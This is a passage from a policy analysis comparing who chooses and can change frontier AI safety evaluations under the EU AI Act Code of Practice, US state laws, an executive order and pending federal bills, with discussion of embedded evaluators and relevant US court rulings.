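By early December 2026, there was no public sign that the AI Office had completed an evaluation of its own. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). A year earlier, the Code's chairs had called for 100 in the office's AI safety unit. The office can also draw on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and a new scientific adviser from Oxford who will support model testing, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The panel advises the office and national authorities on subjects including evaluation methods and model classification, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission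 sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026).

Most leading Western developers have accepted the safety chapter. Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the Code's signatories, and xAI signed the safety chapter, according to extracts from the Commission's website collected by AI for Less Suffering. Anthropic said in July 2025 that it would sign, while Meta said it would not. Signatories also belong to a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that works on applying the Code consistently.

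The chairs recommended reviewing the Code regularly, for instance every two years, with emergency updates only in exceptional cases. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow about a hundredfold between reviews. A code that named particular tests would be outdated before its next review, but one that requires state-of-the-art testing might still work.

### The objection that developers control the method

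Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the AI Office is enforcing definitions it has little power over. Developers still partly decide what compliance and safety mean, using their own criteria and internal knowledge. They choose what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and she says nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public list of such choices, which would show each developer's decisions without dictating them.

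Her description is too strong when applied to companies that signed the Code. They must record their key decisions, justify their choice of methods, and tell the AI Office how they ran and scored each relevant evaluation. But the public sees only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce a systemic risk. Her proposal would therefore help outsiders more than the regulator.

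Critics can also point to the Code's term "best practice", which depends on what developers accept. If they all test badly, bad testing could become the norm. Developers commented on drafts of the Code and now discuss with the AI Office how to apply it. A harmonised standard might give them more influence, because large companies can afford to send staff to years of committee meetings and most universities and campaign groups can't.

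The best reply is that the Code contains several requirements that developers had reason to resist. They must let independent evaluators test their models, including versions with few safeguards, and must not retaliate against evaluators for publishing their findings. They can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. The Code also requires state-of-the-art evaluations, so developers can't excuse a weakness by showing that they all share it. And officials could hardly have written useful rules on elicitation without drawing on what the companies knew.

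This reply depends on whether the AI Office can recognise better methods than the ones developers use. It cannot do that from developers' reports alone, so it would need to run some tests itself. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories, which would provide the necessary access, but the EU would still have to find people to staff them.

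## Who chooses the evaluations under US frontier AI laws and bills

US state laws let developers choose their own tests, as the EU does, but give no regulator the EU AI Office's power to find those tests inadequate. The federal government already tests some models under an executive order, and three proposals in Congress would divide the choice of tests between regulators and private verifiers in different ways.

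### State laws that enforce the developer's own method

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model's abilities could cause a catastrophe, how it tests for those abilities, and how it draws on recognised standards and best practices. SB 53 doesn't name any tests or set a quality standard for them. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's approval.

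A testing method therefore becomes binding only if a company has promised to use it. Suppose a company promises in its framework to run the invented 300-question biology test and hold back any model that scores above 60 percent. If it releases a model that scored 62 percent, California can seek a fine of up to $1 million. A company that promised only "appropriate testing" would have almost nothing to violate. This gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague, though customers and journalists may think less of a vague one.

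A company can also rewrite a promise that has become inconvenient. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) says in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises in the past two years, and that no outside standard prevented them.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 went further than California's law by banning the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court could have applied that standard whatever was in the company's own framework. The governor signed the act that December on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amended version drops the ban and closely follows California's law. It takes effect in January 2027. It also makes an office in New York's financial regulator responsible for overseeing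 developers, so officials there may be better placed than California's to ask more of them.

American frontier AI laws now usually require developers to publish a framework. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus among regulators on this approach. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the framework duties in a June 2026 federal draft closely tracked the state laws. How strict such laws are will depend partly on how officials enforce them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

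### A classified test of cyber abilities

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, provides for a classified government assessment of models' cyber abilities. The government picks the test and can change it without telling anyone. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that developers can choose whether to give national security agencies early access, and the order does not let the government approve or block a release.

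In practice the government has had more influence than that. ARI says that in June the administration effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos models and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, ARI's later blueprint for a federal law, says the administration is regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria".

Keeping this kind of test secret prevents developers from training models on its tasks, and publishing realistic hacking tasks might help attackers. But outside researchers cannot find mistakes in a secret test or suggest a better one. A developer that agrees to an agency's request to delay a model may also have nothing to challenge in court, because American courts normally review only an agency's final decisions.

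### Licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in July 2026. Its sections on safety frameworks and verifiers name no test and leave the choice largely to "independent verification organizations", private bodies that the Commerce Department would license.

An organisation seeking a verifier's licence would submit a plan listing the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposed to use and explaining how it would keep them up to date. A new Under Secretary of Commerce could license the organisation only after finding every element of the plan adequate. Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would each have to hire a licensed verifier. The verifier would report to the developer and the government at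 the same time, at least every six months.

Verifiers would judge whether a developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $200 billion of benefits but might cause a $10 trillion disaster. If the verifier multiplied probability by damage, the model would pass with a 1 percent chance of disaster (an expected loss of $100 billion) but fail with a 3 percent chance ($300 billion). No existing evaluation can distinguish between those two probabilities for an unprecedented disaster, so much would depend on the verifier's judgement.

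The bill does more than most laws to keep methods current. The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if new technology has made its methods obsolete. A verifier can also lose its licence for departing from its plan, but only if the departure materially impairs its work. It could therefore probably adopt a better test without waiting for approval, unlike a laboratory that wants to use an unlisted water test.

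The developer chooses which verifier to hire, so a lenient verifier may win more business. However, a verifier loses its licence if a model it has verified turns out to be unacceptably risky, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. This penalty only works if someone discovers the problem.

The bill is less flexible about which models it covers. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting both the first training run and later modifications, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The Under Secretary must review this threshold every two years but may only raise it. If developers learned to build dangerous models with fewer operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

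Much would also depend on the Under Secretary, an appointee of the Commerce Secretary who would write the rules and license the verifiers. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on LessWrong, focuses on this weakness. Still, in a statement collected by Capitol Releases, a policy director at AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date. LawAI, a legal research institute, had said in a commentary that Congress should not pass the preceding draft, partly because it overrode too many state laws.

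LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the July bill as pending in a House committee. Trahan has since published a revised version, which leaves stronger state laws in place. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls it the least prescriptive of the three current proposals because it contains no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined it.

### Approval before release and evaluators inside companies

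Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect turn the Trump administration's current practice into law. A regulator in the Commerce Department would establish the evaluations, but independent verification organisations would check the models, as under the FRONTIER Act.

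Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test each model before the company used it internally or released it. Models would have to meet safety standards set by the government, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, could also require companies to limit how fast their models' abilities grow. The proposal is still a discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican. One of the Democrats says it is "built to adapt as the technology changes" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

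It would adapt only once its measures had begun. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would begin after 18 months. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow 32-fold in that period. The July FRONTIER text has a similar delay. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have up to a year to hire a verifier after the first suitable one received its licence.

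A shorter deadline would not necessarily help, because an agency can issue a rule on time without having a good test to put in it. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, including severe-risk evaluations and outside audits, rely on methods "that do not yet exist". The institute describes the blueprint as a sequence of steps whose prerequisites OpenAI left unstated. The same problem affects any bill that requires verifiers to judge catastrophic risk before anyone has agreed how to measure it.

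### ARI's blueprint

ARI's plan distinguishes compliance, which is whether a developer follows its published framework, from adequacy, which is whether that framework is good enough. SB 53 deals only with compliance. Under the July FRONTIER text, private organisations assess both. They audit large developers' compliance every year, and a licensed verifier judges adequacy at the very largest. ARI would eventually let private examiners check compliance but would never let them decide adequacy, because that decision also shapes future policy.

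Each developer would propose its own tests in its framework and explain why they were sufficient. Government teams would test the models themselves and inspect each developer's practices. The regulator would update the minimum standards on a fixed cycle, using the developers' research, independent studies and its examiners' findings. If one developer found a stronger safety measure, the regulator could expect more of every developer in the next cycle.

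ARI would bring in private verifiers in phases because it thinks no healthy market for them exists yet. At first, the government would do all the examinations. Then, for each type of risk, it would examine developers alongside an accredited verifier chosen by the developer. In the last phase, two verifiers would examine each developer, one chosen by the developer and one by the government. This would limit a developer's ability to get a lenient result by choosing a lenient verifier, since the government's verifier could contradict the developer's. The government would still do some examinations itself, so that its staff kept their skills and could check the verifiers' work.

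ARI's plan could make tests harder to change because a new standard may never offer the public a lower safety margin than the last one. For example, an old test might find a dangerous ability in 5 percent of a model's attempts, while a better test finds it in 15 percent of the same model's attempts. Allowing 15 percent on the new test would preserve the margin, but it would look to critics like a weaker standard. The regulator would need results from both tests on the same models to show that the margin had not shrunk.

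The table compares the laws and proposals. The FRONTIER row describes the July text.

| Law or proposal | Who picks the test | Who may change it | Can the government stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | The developer | The developer, if it publishes the change | Not for weak testing |
| Executive Order 14409 | The government, in secret | The government, without notice | Not under the order itself |
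| FRONTIER Act | A licensed verifier that the developer hires | The verifier, which loses its licence if its methods become obsolete | By emergency order |
| MONITOR Act | A regulator, with private verifiers | The regulator | Yes, because each release needs approval |
| SAFE AI Act | The government and its evaluators | The government | Yes |
| ARI's blueprint | The developer proposes and the government judges | The government, on a fixed cycle | By emergency order, which lapses after 72 hours unless the government goes to court |

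### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two developers have already given outside evaluators access without a law requiring it. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom bank supervisors station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI announced agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

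These arrangements rely on trusting the evaluator rather than a fixed test. If an evaluator working inside a company notices that a model has learned to recognise a standard test, they can write a new one the next day without asking a legislature or regulator. The evaluator can also see what no test of the finished model would show, such as which experiments the staff abandoned. Banks' risk models went wrong partly because supervisors saw too little of what the banks knew.

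The right to publish matters because these evaluators cannot stop a release and can do little more than say so publicly if they find that a company's tests are poor. Anthropic's promise not to veto reports is therefore more important than the number of staff it admitted. The scopes OpenAI agreed with its evaluators could limit them more than its right to redact does, since they may have nothing to publish on subjects outside those scopes. The EU's Code of Practice normally limits publication delays to 30 business days, and a company that breaks its commitments under the Code must answer to a regulator.

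The companies can also end these arrangements. Evaluators who depend on being invited back may hesitate to write a damaging report, even if nobody asks them to soften it. They may also come to see the company's staff as colleagues. METR works inside both companies, so a blind spot in its approach could affect the oversight of two leading developers.

Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, called truly independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions, and wants a law requiring all companies to have them. The SAFE AI Act would go furthest in this direction because its evaluators would work for the government, so a company could not dismiss them. But government evaluators might be less free to publish than METR, particularly on cyber abilities, since officials already keep those assessments secret.

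### Lawsuits against a vague standard

A developer facing a fine under an open standard could argue that it had no fair warning of what the standard required. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court threw out penalties against broadcasters because the FCC had tightened its indecency policy after the programmes aired. An AI regulator would have the same problem if it decided that a test was no longer good enough and then fined a developer for using it the year before. It could avoid this by announcing new expectations before enforcing them. Courts accept more vagueness in business regulation than in criminal law, but the July FRONTIER text allows fines of $1 million a day for breaches of its transparency duties, so companies would have good reason to sue.

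Disputes over what a statute means have become riskier for agencies. For 40 years, courts accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. The case concerned a fishing law that let the government require boats to carry observers but did not specify who would pay for those on herring boats. The agency told the owners to pay, at an estimated cost of up to $710 a day, and they sued.

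Before *Loper Bright*, a court would probably have accepted any sensible definition of "acceptable" risk that the Commerce Department chose. A judge could now reject a sensible definition because another one fitted the statute better. But the ruling still lets Congress expressly give an agency discretion, for instance by authorising it to define a term or to require whatever is "appropriate". A court then checks only that the agency stayed within its authority and gave good reasons. A bill can therefore keep its standard open, but it has to state who may fill in the details. It should also settle practical matters such as who pays embedded evaluators and what they may see.

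In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political importance. So a regulator could hardly use a general power to "establish evaluations" to stop a company from releasing its main product. The SAFE AI Act seems to avoid this problem by stating explicitly that the government may limit the growth of models' abilities.

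Although the state laws set no standard for testing, companies might also challenge them by arguing that the duty to publish a framework forces them to speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define hate speech and disinformation. A law requiring developers to publish test results is easier to defend than one requiring their opinions about how much risk is acceptable, because test results are closer to plain facts.

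### Lawsuits against a prescribed test

A rule that names a test avoids much of the argument over fair warning, but opponents can challenge the test itself. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Department of Transportation* (1972), carmakers challenged a federally required crash test. The law required objective standards, and the appeals court found that the agency had not specified the test dummy well enough. Details such as neck flexibility could change the result, so two laboratories might have reached different conclusions about the same car. The court sent the rule back until the agency had a better dummy.

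AI tests would face the same objection, because scores depend on details such as a prompt's format. A developer whose model narrowly failed could hire an expert to show that the model would have passed with different formatting. Specifying the prompts and software in the rule would answer that objection, but newer models may need different ones.

Opponents can also sue over what a named method covers, as Utah did when it argued that imputation was a form of sampling. Even simple drafting mistakes can matter. The July FRONTIER text lets the Under Secretary raise the compute threshold in "subsection (l) of section 2", but section 2 numbers its definitions and has no subsection (l). The twelfth definition is of a frontier model and *l* is the twelfth letter, so the intended meaning is clear and a court would probably correct the mistake.

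The risk continues after the first lawsuits are over. Under *Corner Post v. Federal Reserve* (2024), the six-year limit for challenging a federal rule starts when the rule first harms the company that sues. A developer founded in 2035 could therefore challenge a test the government adopted in 2027, and by 2035 the evidence for that test would look weak.

An agency might try to avoid all this by putting the test in guidance, which it can change quickly. But if officials treat the guidance as compulsory, a court can throw it out because the public had no chance to comment. An appeals court did so in *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000), a case about guidance on how factories and power plants should monitor their emissions. The FRONTIER Act limits this shortcut by requiring public notice and comment for every regulation issued under it.

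### Limits on leaving the choice to private bodies

The Constitution also limits Congress's power to let private bodies choose the tests. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers set binding hours and wages for their competitors. Private bodies may still help a regulator if the regulator stays in charge. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court upheld an arrangement in which a private company calculated telephone charges but a federal agency made the decisions.

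In a dispute over horse racing, courts allowed a private authority to write federal rules once a government agency could overrule it on the merits. Congress had let the authority write safety rules for the sport, and the Federal Trade Commission could reject them only if they were inconsistent with the law. An appeals court struck this down in November 2022. Within weeks, Congress let the Commission change the rules itself, and courts then upheld the authority's power to write them.

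The FRONTIER Act's verifiers probably satisfy this test when they choose their methods, because the Under Secretary approves their plans and can revoke their licences. It is less certain that their remedies satisfy it, because a verifier's plan must include a procedure for "prescribing" corrective action. If a developer had to obey without a government decision, it could reasonably argue that a private body was regulating it. ARI's blueprint avoids this problem because only the government can impose a binding consequence.

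A federal agency can write a private committee's standard into its regulations, but it must specify a particular edition. If the committee improves an AI test six months later, developers must still follow the old edition until the agency amends its rule. This keeps the committee from changing the law by itself, but it also fixes the test method in law while experts keep revising the standard.

### Why people may reject a sound method

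The classified cyber assessment may be the best test of its kind, since intelligence agencies know a great deal about hacking. But a company that has to delay a model cannot check whether the test was fair, nor can its competitors check whether the government treated everyone alike. An administration could favour a company it liked, and an administration that had been fair could not easily prove it. Careful reasoning by the official in charge would not remove the suspicion of favouritism, just as it did not remove suspicion about the refusal to adjust the 1990 census.

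The government could reduce this problem without revealing the test by publishing the criteria for delaying a model, letting outside experts with security clearances review the tasks, and releasing old tasks once they are harmless. In August 2026, the White House invited AI companies to review its safety framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026). This may have improved the framework, but it could not reassure people who think the companies already have too much influence.

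Rules written by companies face the opposite objection. In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and reads like a victory for the company's business interests. Anthropic may have had good technical reasons for its choices, but those interests gave critics an obvious reason to doubt them.

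Groups from more than one political camp share that distrust. In a letter to Senate leaders posted by ARI (2026), groups including Public Citizen, Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies asked that the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards. They welcomed the companies' recent steps towards openness but said voluntary commitments go only as far as the companies allow.

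The latest federal arrangement is also voluntary. On 3 December 2026, the leaders of the White House's AI task force and of AI companies set deadlines for four goals in an accord that Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls nonbinding. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, with deadlines in January for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). The companies will thus hire their own auditors, who will start work before the standards are due.
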